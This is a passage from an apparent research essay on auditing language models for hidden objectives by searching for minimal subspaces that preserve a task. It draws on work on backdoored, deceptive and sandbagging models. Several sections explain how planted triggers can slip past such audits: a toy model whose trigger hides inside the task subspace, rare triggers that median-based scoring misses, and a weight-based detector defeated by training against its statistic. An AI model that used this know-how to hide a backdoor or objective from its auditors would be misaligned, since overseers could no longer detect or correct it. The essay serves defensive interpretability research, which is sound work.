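Christiano's intuition covers only some bad objectives. A commenter pointed out that the smallest circuit might pursue useful stand-ins for the intended goal, even in environments where they no longer serve it. Christiano agreed, and limited the argument to systems that do the task as a means to something else. The button-presser falls outside that limit because the wrong objective directly produces its behavior, so there is no extra layer of scheming to remove. Another objection in the discussion was that the smallest circuit for a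 varied set of tasks might itself train a new model for each task, and one of those models might be deceptive. Christiano also conceded that a system could scramble its reasoning so thoroughly that no efficient procedure could find the smaller circuit, even if one exists.

The full model of a deceptive system may still reveal the deception. Hubinger and colleagues argue that deception probably takes extra computation, since the system must do the task and also keep checking for an opportunity to defect. The check would run even on ordinary task inputs, where it never finds an opportunity. They add that on a complex task, this extra computation could be small compared with what the task itself requires.

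### A two-number model

A network small enough to solve by hand shows how a trigger can end up on either side of the cut. At some layer, its activation is a pair of numbers $(a, t)$. The number $a$ is 1 or −1 with equal chance and represents the answer to a yes-or-no question. The number $t$ is 1 if the prompt contains a hidden trigger and 0 if it does not, and no task input contains the trigger. The network computes the output logit

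$$z = a + 3t,$$

and says "yes" with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. On task inputs, this probability is 73% when $a$ is 1 and 27% when $a$ is −1. The trigger raises these to 98% and 88%, so the model nearly always says "yes" whatever the question.

An auditor now looks for a one-dimensional subspace that passes a retention test, setting whatever lies outside it to 0. Take the direction $(1, m)$. After projection onto it, the logit is

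$$\frac{(a + mt)(1 + 3m)}{1 + m^2}.$$

When $t$ is 0, this equals $a$ only if $1 + 3m = 1 + m^2$, so $m$ must be 0 or 3. The formula doesn't cover the direction $(0, 1)$, which fails because it loses $a$ entirely. So only two subspaces preserve the output perfectly, those spanned by $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 3)$.

Both $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 3)$ have zero KL divergence from the full model on task inputs. On triggered inputs, $(1, 0)$ deletes the trigger, so the logit stays at $a$. The divergence is then 0.24 nats when $a$ is 1 and 0.83 nats when $a$ is −1, or about 0.53 on average. The direction $(1, 3)$ keeps the full model's logit of $a + 3t$, so its divergence is still zero.

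The task data don't distinguish between the two directions, so a search could return either, depending on where it starts. If it returns $(1, 0)$, the auditor studies a model with no trigger. If it returns $(1, 3)$, the trigger is in the part the auditor has labelled as the task.

The remainders are misleading as well. The remainder of $(1, 0)$ is the $t$ axis, where activity is zero on every task input. The remainder of $(1, 3)$ is the direction $(3, -1)$, where activity varies with $a$ across task inputs but has no effect on the output, because $3 + 3 \times (-1) = 0$. An auditor looking for suspicious activity on task inputs would therefore find it only in the second remainder, even though the first contains the working trigger.

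Adding triggered inputs to the task distribution distinguishes $(1, 0)$ from $(1, 3)$. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs contain the trigger, the average divergence is about $0.53\varepsilon$ nats for $(1, 0)$ and still zero for $(1, 3)$. Exact sufficiency then rules out $(1, 0)$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$, but an approximate test may not. The divergence for $(1, 0)$ is about 0.0005 nats at a trigger rate of 0.1% and about 0.05 at 10%. A researcher who accepted any subspace with a divergence below 0.001 would accept $(1, 0)$ at the lower rate and reject it at the higher one.

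Combining measurements across training steps can hide even more. Kean and Boix-Adsera score each subspace by its median divergence over five logged training steps, with 16 prompts per step, because single-step estimates are very noisy. At a trigger rate of 0.1%, about 98% of 16-prompt batches would contain no triggered prompt, so the median would almost never reflect the trigger's effect.

A real trigger resembles both directions at different depths. The developers of Gaperon-8B, an open language model, planted in its pretraining data a nine-token Latin phrase that switches its output from English to French. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the signal through the model's 32 layers. Attention heads in the early layers assemble the phrase at the last token. In much of the middle and later layers, linear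 probes that reliably recognise ordinary French classify the triggered text as English, yet corrupting the last token's activation at any layer stops the switch. The MLP in the final layer then turns the signal into French and accounts for about 63% of the total effect.

A middle-layer subspace fitted to untriggered text would probably lose this signal, as $(1, 0)$ does, because little in that text would require it. By the final layer, the model processes triggered French and ordinary French in the same way, so a subspace that preserved the choice between the two languages there would probably carry the trigger too, as $(1, 3)$ does. Kulumba and colleagues did not test this. They also warn that the direction for ordinary French is unstable across layers 16 to 29, so their evidence that the signal is orthogonal to that direction is weaker than their evidence that the signal exists.

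Kean and Boix-Adsera found a similar merging in the late layers of Qwen3-8B. By the last layer they examined, the model was using the logic subspace to print "1" or "2". Ablating the subspace cut accuracy on general-knowledge questions to zero when the answers were labelled 1 and 2, but did not reduce it when the labels were A and B.

### When correct answers and outputs disagree

A difference between a subspace fitted to correct answers and one fitted to the model's outputs is, by itself, weak evidence of a hidden objective. The two-number model shows why. Let the correct answer be "yes" when $a$ is 1 and "no" when $a$ is −1, and leave out the trigger. If an auditor scores subspaces by accuracy, every direction $(1, m)$ with $m$ above −1/3 gets a perfect score, and these make up 60% of all directions. If the auditor instead rewards high probability on the correct answer, the best choice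 is $m \approx 0.72$, which raises that probability from 73% to 89%. No hidden objective has affected any of the outputs, but the model is less confident than its activations would allow, so the best direction matches neither $(1, 0)$ nor $(1, 3)$.

Now suppose a tenth of the inputs contain the trigger. Matching the model's output requires $m = 3$, but getting every answer right requires $m$ to be between −1/3 and 1, because at higher values the trigger can turn a "no" into a "yes". No single direction can therefore do both. On a triggered question whose answer is "no", the $(1, 3)$ model outputs "yes" with 88% probability and the $(1, 0)$ model outputs "no" with 73%. The network confidently gives the wrong answer even though its activations contain the right one in a form that its own output layer can use. Comparing outputs question by question reveals this conflict. The angle between the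 two subspaces is not enough to identify it, because a difference in confidence could produce the same angle.

Even this pattern can arise without a hidden objective. *Inside-Out* (2025) studied hidden knowledge, its term for facts that a language model encodes internally but does not express. Nobody had trained the models to withhold anything, but in extreme cases a model internally ranked the correct answer above the wrong ones and almost never produced it, even when the researchers sampled its answers many times.

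The disagreement becomes a warning sign when it follows a pattern that ordinary incompetence would not produce. For example, a model might fail easy questions on one topic while passing harder ones on others, make errors that consistently favour one party, or start answering correctly when someone removes an irrelevant detail from the prompt. Each pattern gives the auditor a specific condition to test. A sandbagging model that imitates a weaker one would avoid the most obvious of these patterns, but a different check might still work. *Option-Order Randomisation* describes a 2024 finding by Tice and colleagues that adding random noise to a model's weights can reveal hidden capabilities, because the noise disrupts the underperformance more than the underlying skill. If a model gets better at a task when noise is added, ignorance is unlikely to explain its earlier mistakes.

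Agreement between the two subspaces offers little reassurance. The task outputs stay correct when a trigger is absent from the task, a computation goes unexpressed or a deceptive model behaves well, so the two targets coincide and the comparison finds no difference. The comparison also requires the correct answers, whereas Kean and Boix-Adsera's method does not, because it fits the model's own output, mistakes included. On their syllogisms, the intact models were right about 99% of the time, so the choice of target made little difference. It would matter much more on the rewritten deduction task, where Qwen3-8B gets about a quarter of the questions wrong.

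### Same behaviour, different internals

The natural reply to the equivalence argument is that two models can behave identically on a distribution and still differ inside, so an auditor should look at the internals of the full model. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove how large this difference can be in a simple case, a linear network with one hidden layer. They divide the directions of the input into relevant ones, which help to predict the target, irrelevant ones, which vary in the training data but do not help, and unobserved ones, which never vary in the data. For inputs $X$, the hidden layer of a network that fits the data as well as possible has the form

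$$H = Q\sqrt{S}V^\top X + \Gamma_1 P_i X.$$

The data determine $S$ and $V$, which describe the relevant directions, and $P_i$, which picks out the irrelevant ones. But $Q$ can be almost any matrix that keeps the relevant directions distinct, and the only constraint on $\Gamma_1$ is a condition ensuring that the output weights can cancel any interference. The researchers used this freedom to arrange the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing any of the outputs.

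An unexpressed computation corresponds to an irrelevant direction, which is present in the hidden layer but has no effect on the output because of the output weights. An absent trigger corresponds to an unobserved direction, which the training data do not constrain. The reply is therefore right that a hidden objective can leave traces in a model whose task behaviour is perfect. But an auditor can't find these traces in a minimal sufficient representation, because it discards these differences. Even in the full model, there may be no trace on the inputs the auditor uses.

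A strange internal pattern need not mean a hidden goal. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation of the networks' behaviour. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that one algorithm could match different subspaces of the same network. An auditor who finds an unexpected computation has reason to investigate it, but still has to show what it does.

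Braun and colleagues find that much of this freedom disappears when a network must stay accurate even if its weights are perturbed, because it then has to use a representation determined by the task. Neither robustness to noisy inputs nor good generalisation has this effect. Requiring robustness to weight perturbations would leave auditors with fewer harmless oddities to investigate, but it would also tend to remove unused computation that might have exposed a hidden objective.

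Auditors can better judge which internal differences matter when they have a trusted reference model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of 33 model organisms with those of the same models before fine-tuning, using only the first five tokens of random text unrelated to the planted behaviour. The average difference often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, and an AI agent with access to this difference identified specific details over 30 times better than agents that could only prompt the models. This recovers some of what compression loses, because the auditor needs neither the trigger nor a task on which the objective shows. But the researchers suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, and mixing ordinary pretraining data into the fine-tuning mostly removed them.

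Weights can reveal a trigger without anyone running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly fine-tuning had changed a model's response to each token in its vocabulary. The raw scores were nearly useless because two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same model ranked the tokens similarly (correlation 0.78). Khilar then compared each score with its normal range across several clean fine-tunes. In all 14 ordinary test cases, which covered two small models, the token that now ranked highest belonged to the trigger phrase.

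The method found a correlate of the trigger, not its mechanism. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. When Khilar trained models with a penalty on the statistic that the method measures, the method failed every time, although the trigger worked as well as before. Cryptographers have also shown that, for some kinds of network, a person who constructs the weights directly can plant a trigger that no efficient auditor could detect by examining them. The full model then differs from a clean one, as the reply says it can, but the auditor has no practical way to find the difference.

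## How close trained networks come to minimal representations

Large models keep much more information than any single task needs, which makes them harder to audit using minimal representations. If training removed everything that a network's task does not need, any surplus information would need an explanation, and a hidden objective would be an obvious candidate. An influential theory of deep learning predicts that training comes close to doing this, but the theory has not held up well.

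### The bottleneck theory of deep learning

*Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) treats the layers of a network as successive summaries of its input. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so later layers cannot recover information about the target that an earlier layer has lost.

An ideal layer would keep all the information about the target and as little else as possible, which is the bottleneck trade-off applied to each layer. Tishby and Zaslavsky argued that this compression helps a network generalise, because their worst-case error bound grows with the complexity of the representation. But they saw no reason to believe the training methods of the time would reach the optimum.

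Two years later, *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* reported that ordinary training comes very close to minimal representations, at least in tiny networks. The inputs were all 4,096 possible 12-bit strings, each representing a pattern of points on a sphere, and rotating the sphere did not change the label. The patterns fall into 64 groups, each made up of patterns that are rotations of one another. A layer that kept only a pattern's group would therefore hold at most 6 of the input's 12 bits and lose no information about the label.

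The researchers trained 50 networks from different random starting points. To estimate the information in each layer, they divided every neuron's output range into 30 bins. For the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over thousands of further passes, they lost information about the input and ended up close to the theoretical bound. The researchers proposed that once the error is small, the weight updates are mostly noise, which erases any detail not needed to predict the label. Networks trained on only 5% of the patterns also lost information about the input, but they lost information about the label at the same time.

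### Why the measurements were misleading

Andrew Saxe and colleagues objected in 2018 that this compression can result from the choice of activation function, according to *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026). The tiny networks used tanh, which maps every value into the range from −1 to 1. As the weights grow during training, more outputs move close to −1 or 1 and fall into the same outermost bins, so the estimate can drop even if the network is not selectively keeping the information relevant to the label.

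*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) found that in a network with no randomness and an activation function like tanh, two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activations. The activations therefore identify the input, so the mutual information between them, $I(X;T)$, equals the input's full 12 bits in every layer throughout training. Even a layer of two neurons holds all 12 bits, in the far decimal places of its activations. If the inputs are continuous, $I(X;T)$ is infinite.

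The falling curves therefore cannot show a loss of mutual information. If two inputs produce outputs of 0.9991 and 0.9992, a scheme with 30 bins treats them as identical, but a finer one separates them. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins small enough, the estimate settled at the full information in the input.

They concluded that the binned estimate measures clustering, or how tightly a network packs together inputs of the same class. They then added a little random noise to every neuron, which makes the mutual information finite and sensitive to the distances between activations. A digit classifier made about 50 errors both with a small amount of noise and without it. In these noisy networks, the mutual information fell as inputs of the same class moved closer together, though not in every case. They also found evidence that compression may not be what makes networks generalise.

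Measured by exact mutual information, each layer of a deterministic network of this kind retains all the information in the input, so an auditor cannot use this measure to judge whether a remainder is unusually large.

### Usable information

In 2020 Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that avoids this problem by counting only the information that a chosen family of predictors, $\mathcal{V}$, can extract:

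$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(T \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\,|\,T).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|T)$ is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve from $T$, where loss is the negative log of the probability given to the right answer. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest average loss without $T$. If the family contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear classifiers with weights of limited size, a difference in the fourth decimal place of $T$ adds almost nothing to the result.

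Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase as a network processes its input. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the target is their product. The pair determines the target, so the mutual information is one bit. But no linear classifier has a lower average loss than one that ignores the input and gives each answer a probability of 50%, so the linearly usable information is zero. A layer that multiplies the two numbers raises it to one bit.

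A linear probe estimates usable information for linear classifiers, so it can show which information in a layer is easy to extract. The result depends on the chosen family of classifiers, though. If a hidden objective is encoded in a form that later layers can use but linear classifiers can't, a linear probe won't detect it.

### Compression in large language models

Conklin and colleagues tested the bottleneck theory on large language models, using a coarse estimator that is cheap enough to run on them. It scales each activation to unit length, compares its direction with 100 random directions, and turns the similarities into 100 probabilities. Averaging these probabilities over many tokens gives a distribution whose entropy, $H(Z)$, shows how widely the activations spread. The information about the input is then

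$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) - \sum_x p(x)\,H(Z\,|\,X=x),$$

averaged over layers and scaled so that the maximum entropy is 1. The input $X$ is the current token, with up to three earlier tokens in some versions, and $Y$ is the text that follows, cut to the same length. The ratio $I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z)$ measures how efficient the compression is. It approaches 1 when nearly everything the activations hold about the input is also informative about what comes next.

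The main test used OLMo2 7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. The two phases appeared again, with information about the following text rising first. Then, at about the time the prediction loss levelled off, information about the input began to fall and the ratio began to climb. The 32-billion-parameter version went through the same phases. The 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase but then drifted slowly away from the bound.

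Across 47 open models, the ratio correlated at 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks. The paper's headline correlation of 0.76 is for a different quantity, the information that activations hold about which of two responses people preferred.

These results are weaker evidence of minimality than they appear. The estimates cover at most four tokens of context, although the test passages were up to 512 tokens long, so they leave out any information a model retains from earlier tokens. No representation can cross the bound, but the true limit for this data may be lower, and the researchers could not compute it for natural language with large vocabularies. A model's distance from the bound therefore doesn't show how far it is from the best achievable compression.

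A high ratio does not imply sufficiency either, because a representation can score well while holding very little information. The highest token-level value of $I(X;Z)$ in any finished model was 0.15, while the input and the following text shared 0.7 on the same scale for the largest vocabulary the researchers could analyse. With 100 reference directions, the estimator can measure at most about 6.6 bits per layer, so it may miss fine detail that a probe could read.

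In the Llama family, post-training increased the information about human preferences but barely changed $I(X;Z)$. A model's preferences can apparently change without much effect on its overall compression, so an auditor could not rely on the ratio to detect a newly trained objective.

### Answers to questions nobody asked

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured surplus information more directly. They showed images to three vision-language models (Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B) and asked them to say in one word whether a particular object was present. A minimal representation of the correct answer would hold one bit. The researchers then trained linear probes to read other facts about the image from the residual stream just before the model answered.

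The probes recovered far more than one bit. When the question about a photograph concerned something else, they could still tell whether a person was present with 93% to 94% accuracy, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. For computer-generated scenes of simple objects, they identified the size of the object in question with 83% to 89% accuracy. The researchers describe the decoding as near-ceiling for almost everything, but that overstates the results for the other objects in these scenes. Accuracy on their colours, sizes, materials and shapes ranged from 56% to 87%, where guessing again scores 50%.

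Some of this information reaches the output. A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, then converts the scores into probabilities. The top two logits, for "Yes" and "No", contained almost no information about the rest of the image. But for Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy at detecting an unmentioned person rose from 50% with two logits to 73% with about 70 and 92% with more than 400. Even the top 20, which many commercial services expose, were enough to recover several attributes at better than chance, though much less accurately.

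Whether the unmentioned person counts as surplus therefore depends on the target. The information belongs in the remainder if the target is the answer "yes" or "no", but an exact minimal representation of the model's full output distribution has to keep it. An approximate test might still count it as surplus, because KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens. If the intact model gives an irrelevant token a probability of two in a million and the cut-down model gives it one in a million, the change adds only about 0.0000004 nats to the divergence.

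These findings are compatible with those of Conklin and colleagues, because a model can be close to minimal for predicting text in general and far from minimal for one question about one image. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that the bottleneck defines the best representation for a specific target, but a general-purpose model has to serve targets that nobody specified in advance. They add that the residual stream tends to inhibit compression because it carries earlier information forward. The measurement methods also differ, since a probe trained to find one attribute can detect detail that 100 random directions would blur. An auditor's declared task is usually much closer to the single question than to predicting all text, so the auditor should expect the representation to contain a lot of information the task doesn't need.

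### What a sequence predictor has to remember

Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, defines exactly what a predictor of sequences needs to keep. It puts two histories in the same causal state when they give the same probabilities for the entire future:

$$x_{1:t} \sim x'_{1:s} \iff P(\text{future}\,|\,x_{1:t}) = P(\text{future}\,|\,x'_{1:s}).$$

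This is the grouping rule for a minimal sufficient representation whose target is the whole future. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes these states as the sufficient statistics for an optimal predictor.

Predicting only the next token requires less information about the past than predicting everything that follows. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a source that repeatedly outputs 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who joins partway through and sees 01 knows that the random bit is next. An observer who sees 10 can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the fixed one. For both observers, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 for the first observer and has a 25% chance of being 0 for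 the second.

A minimal representation for predicting the next digit would merge these two histories, but a good predictor has to keep them apart because the difference will soon affect its predictions. An auditor who declared the task to be "predict the next digit" would find this distinction in the remainder, even though it would not be evidence of a hidden objective.

When the source has hidden states, the optimal predictor tracks a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, each new token $x$ updates it by Bayes' rule:

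$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

Each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Shai and colleagues looked for belief states in small transformers trained only to predict the next token. One source had three hidden states, and the possible beliefs about which state it was in form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map recovered that fractal from a two-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional residual stream. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input, so the map had not imposed the shape on the data.

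A second source emitted two random bits followed by a third that was 1 only if the first two differed. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the model's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the beliefs themselves ($R^2 = 0.95$), but matched the distances between next-token predictions much less closely ($R^2 = 0.31$). The model therefore kept distinctions that were unnecessary for predicting the next token. The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers, so an auditor who examined one layer would see only part of the extra information that a normal model keeps.

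### From small transformers to language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) found belief states in six open language models. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial sources, 30 of them newly designed. The models had not been trained on such sources. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. Editing the activations to encode a different belief shifted the model's predictions towards those the new belief implied, whereas inserting a random belief did not.

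The activations also held more than the belief state. Probes trained on the activations for one source could recover the beliefs appropriate to a related source more accurately than the true beliefs alone would allow. In most cases, simple readouts trained on the activations also predicted the next letter better than the model's own output, so the activations held useful information that the model did not fully use. Neither result suggests a hidden objective. Balcells and colleagues caution that linear regression can find apparent structure that a model does not encode, and they could not determine whether belief information beyond what is needed to predict the next token affects later predictions.

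With more natural text, the match to theory is approximate. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a model trained on documents whose content followed a hidden variable with eight states. A linear map could recover the model's belief about the variable, but this belief was noisier than the optimal one. The model had therefore lost some relevant information, even though models like it keep much that is irrelevant to any one task.

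Some results suggest that the surplus may at least be orderly. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that when data come from several independent processes, transformers represent each process in its own perpendicular subspace, even if they have room for a joint representation. For five processes with three states each, this takes 10 dimensions instead of 242. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) cites related work from the same year in which transformers trained on constrained random walks first compute a sufficient statistic and then turn it into a prediction. They use the same intermediate representation for several variants of the task. An auditor might therefore be able to separate an unrelated computation cleanly from the declared task. These results give less reason to expect a clean split when the two are related, as with cooking and a bias toward putting chocolate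 in omelettes.

Belief states also offer an ordinary explanation for why a language model infers who its user is. Different people write different things, so Shai and colleagues compare users to separate processes that a model must use context to tell apart. If an auditor finds that a model infers whether the user is a safety researcher, the inference alone is therefore not evidence of a hidden objective. The auditor would have to show that the model uses the inference in a way that text prediction does not explain.

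Researchers cannot yet predict from theory how much surplus is normal for a language model. Nobody can compute the causal states of natural language, and Shai and colleagues expect its belief states to need more dimensions than a residual stream has, so a model would have to compress them in some unknown way. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence* adds that the theory does not predict how a model will handle sequences missing from its training data. An auditor therefore needs an empirical baseline, such as the remainders of comparable models on the same prompts, and should look for differences from it instead of treating a large remainder as suspicious in itself.

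## Finding the smallest subspace that preserves a task

Training leaves far more information in a model's activations than any single task needs, so an auditor who wants a near-minimal representation has to search for one. In September 2026 Kean and Boix-Adsera introduced a procedure for this search called the minimal viable subspace method. They were looking for a language-model counterpart to a human brain network that responds to logical reasoning but not to other tasks.

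### The search

The method treats one layer at a time. At every token, the researchers project the activation onto a candidate subspace, spanned by the columns of a matrix $U$, and set everything outside it to the average for neutral text. They look for the subspace that changes the model's output least. In symbols, they minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(U) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{KL}\left(p(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,p_U(\cdot\,|\,x)\right)\right],$$

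where $x$ is a prompt from the task, $p$ is the intact model's distribution over the next token at the end of the prompt, and $p_U$ is the cut-down model's. The target variable at this stage is the model's own output.

The columns of $U$ must stay perpendicular, which is awkward for gradient descent. The researchers therefore adjust an unconstrained matrix and convert its columns into perpendicular unit vectors at every step. The model's weights stay frozen. Each search takes 1,600 steps. The researchers repeat it from several random starts, at 15 depths in each model, and for a range of ranks, where the rank is the number of dimensions kept.

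To choose the smallest rank that works, they measure how much of the model's accuracy above chance each subspace recovers on held-out prompts:

$$\text{Rec}(U) = \frac{a(U) - c}{a_0 - c}.$$

Here $a(U)$ is the accuracy with only the subspace kept, $a_0$ is the intact model's accuracy and $c$ is chance accuracy. If the intact model scores 99% on a two-way choice and the cut-down model scores 96%, recovery is 0.94. A minimal viable subspace is any subspace that reaches a chosen recovery threshold at the lowest possible rank. The fit preserves the model's own probabilities, but the choice of rank depends on correct answers, so the target variable changes between the two steps. A subspace can therefore reach the threshold even if it has lost some of the model's characteristic mistakes.

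Finally, the researchers ablate the subspace they have found instead of searching for a new one. This tests whether a subspace chosen for being sufficient is also necessary.

### One or two dimensions for logic

The task is one-step logic. Each prompt gives a rule, a fact and a conclusion, and the model must answer 1 if the conclusion follows and 2 if it does not. Given the rule "if A then B", it is valid to infer B from A, or not A from not B. It is a fallacy to infer A from B, or not B from not A. Kean and Boix-Adsera combined these four forms with 48 sets of content, 14 wordings of the rule, and both real and invented words to make 10,720 problems. They fitted the subspaces on problems with real words and 11 of the wordings, then tested them on new content, the other three wordings and invented words.

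The smallest sufficient rank fell with depth. Two of 4,096 dimensions were enough at layer 22 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, and one of 3,840 was enough at layer 21 of 48 in Gemma-4-12B. Averaged over the two models, keeping only the subspace gave accuracies of 0.99, 0.96 and 0.96 on the three test sets, compared with 0.99, 0.97 and 0.97 for the intact models. Removing only the subspace reduced accuracy to 0.51, 0.50 and 0.51, about the level of random guessing.

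Most control tasks showed the opposite pattern. The models could still answer factual questions, recall a word from a list, name the ink colour of a colour word and multiply single digits after the logic subspace was removed. When only the subspace was kept, accuracy fell to chance or below. Accuracy can fall below chance because any response other than a permitted label counts as wrong. The models' predictions of ordinary text also barely changed when the subspace was removed and became much worse when only the subspace was kept.

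The strongest evidence that the subspace matters specifically for logic is that removing one or two dimensions destroys performance on the syllogisms. The control tasks survive that removal, as expected when so little is lost. They fail when only the subspace is retained, which is also expected, because the model has then lost nearly all of its activations at that layer.

The subspace may not contain the reasoning itself. Both tests leave every earlier layer intact, so the model could work out the answer there and use the subspace only to pass it on. Linear probes could classify arguments as valid or invalid almost perfectly by layer 21 in Qwen3-8B and layer 24 in Gemma-4-12B, close to the depths where the small subspaces appeared, which supports this possibility. A subspace that only relayed the answer would pass both tests, so they don't establish that it is core machinery for logic, as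 Kean and Boix-Adsera describe it. An auditor who wanted to see how the model reached its answer would have to work at earlier layers, where the smallest subspaces found are larger.

PrOntoQA, the multi-step deduction task with invented categories, was the exception among the controls because both interventions lowered performance on it. One would expect this if multi-step deduction uses the logic subspace but also needs other activations, such as a record of the intermediate steps. The Qwen3-8B result is hard to interpret, though, because the intact model scores less than 24 points above guessing.

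In the late layers of Qwen3-8B, keeping only a two-dimensional logic subspace also preserved the task of telling English sentences from strings of invented words (from layer 26 onwards) and word recall (from layer 30). These tasks have little in common with logic except that the model answers "1" or "2". By the last layer tested, the subspace carried those two answers, and removing it made accuracy collapse on general-knowledge questions with the same labels. The effect was weaker in Gemma-4-12B, where removing the late subspace also hurt accuracy when the labels were A and B. An auditor needs control tasks with different answer labels to distinguish a subspace that carries the logic from one that carries the answer, because both pass a test on the declared task.

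If ablation reduces task performance to chance, the later layers can no longer use what is left, but the information may still be there. *Beyond Accuracy* found that a new probe could still identify a language after researchers had removed its subspace. In three of the models, removing directions fitted without any language labels also disrupted the original probe substantially, although removing random directions of the same rank did not. A drop in the performance of the later layers or a fixed probe is therefore weak evidence about what the removed directions represent.

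### Why the rank is an upper bound

If a subspace passes the retention test, its rank is sufficient. A failed search doesn't prove that a rank is too small, because gradient descent may have missed a solution. Kean and Boix-Adsera therefore present the rank they find as an upper bound on the true minimum.

The researchers encountered this problem in Qwen3-8B. From layer 6 onwards, a single coordinate of the model's residual stream accounts for 99.98% of the variation around the mean, largely because of very large values at the first token. At layers 6 to 14, the ordinary search stalled at a divergence near $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, at every rank they tried. A cut-down model has this divergence if it assigns 50% to each of two answers when the intact model assigns nearly 100% to one. The researchers then forced the subspace to include that coordinate and one other with unusually large values.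 At layer 6, the divergence fell from about 0.67 to 0.0034 nats. Including only one coordinate reduced it to 0.26, and including four or eight was no better than two.

The forced coordinates count towards the rank, although nothing suggests that they hold information about logic. Later layers may need them just to run normally. If so, they are among the extra directions that can make the smallest causally sufficient subspace larger than the smallest informative one.

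In the later layers, successful subspaces overlap with these huge coordinates no more than chance would predict. So the directions along which activations vary most can be irrelevant to the task, which is the old objection to principal component analysis. *Learning Functional Subspaces for Neural Network Compression* (Bini, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ignoring this harms a compressed model. It used a similar search, with the same kind of KL loss, to choose which directions to remove throughout a model. When the parameters in Llama-2-7B's linear layers were cut by 70%, choosing directions from each layer's statistics gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 223 on Wikipedia text. Learning the directions reduced it to 10.9, compared with 5.5 for the original model.

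### Low rank does not mean little information

The rank of a subspace is its number of coordinates. Even a rank-1 subspace can carry many distinctions, because its one coordinate is a real number. Suppose a model sets that coordinate to 1 for a valid argument and −1 for an invalid one, then adds 0.1 if it infers that the user is a safety researcher. The coordinate can then be 1, 1.1, −1 or −0.9. If the later layers respond only to its sign, the subspace passes both the retention and the ablation test for logic, even though it also records the model's inference about the user. An auditor who took "rank 1" to mean "one bit" would set aside the information about the user as part of the task.

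The projection also keeps its coordinates at every token, so a rank-2 subspace leaves 120 numbers for a 60-token prompt, and attention in the later layers can combine them. The number of dimensions can also overstate how much information is stored. A network that gives each of eight categories its own perpendicular direction uses eight dimensions to store at most three bits.

Kean and Boix-Adsera's plots show that a subspace that preserves a task can also hold information the task doesn't require. In the two-dimensional subspace for Qwen3-8B, activations separated cleanly into valid and invalid arguments, but in Gemma-4-12B they clustered by argument form. Identifying one of four equally common forms takes two bits, one more than the answer requires. A rank-1 subspace had already passed the test in Gemma, so the second dimension may account for some of the extra information. Even so, an auditor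 should examine the retained coordinates as closely as the remainder, for example by checking whether activations within the "valid" group vary with something irrelevant to the task.

### Keeping components instead of directions

Researchers can look for the smallest set of components that performs a task, instead of looking for directions in one layer. A circuit is a set of components, such as attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) or single neurons, together with the connections between them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced three criteria for judging a circuit.

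Their example came from GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They identified a circuit of 26 heads that performs this task. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others direct attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

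A circuit $C$ gets a score $F(C)$, which is the average logit of the right name minus that of the wrong name when every head outside $C$ is fixed at its average output. $F(M)$ is the same quantity for the full model $M$.

A circuit is **faithful** if it performs about as well as the model, so that

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. The 26-head circuit was off by 0.46, against a full score of 3.56, so it kept 87% of the model's performance.

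It is **complete** if it continues to match the model when the same parts are missing from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. This guards against missing a second mechanism. If a model runs two identical circuits side by side and either is enough, one of them is faithful on its own. But if researchers remove that one, the model carries on working while the proposed circuit has nothing left.

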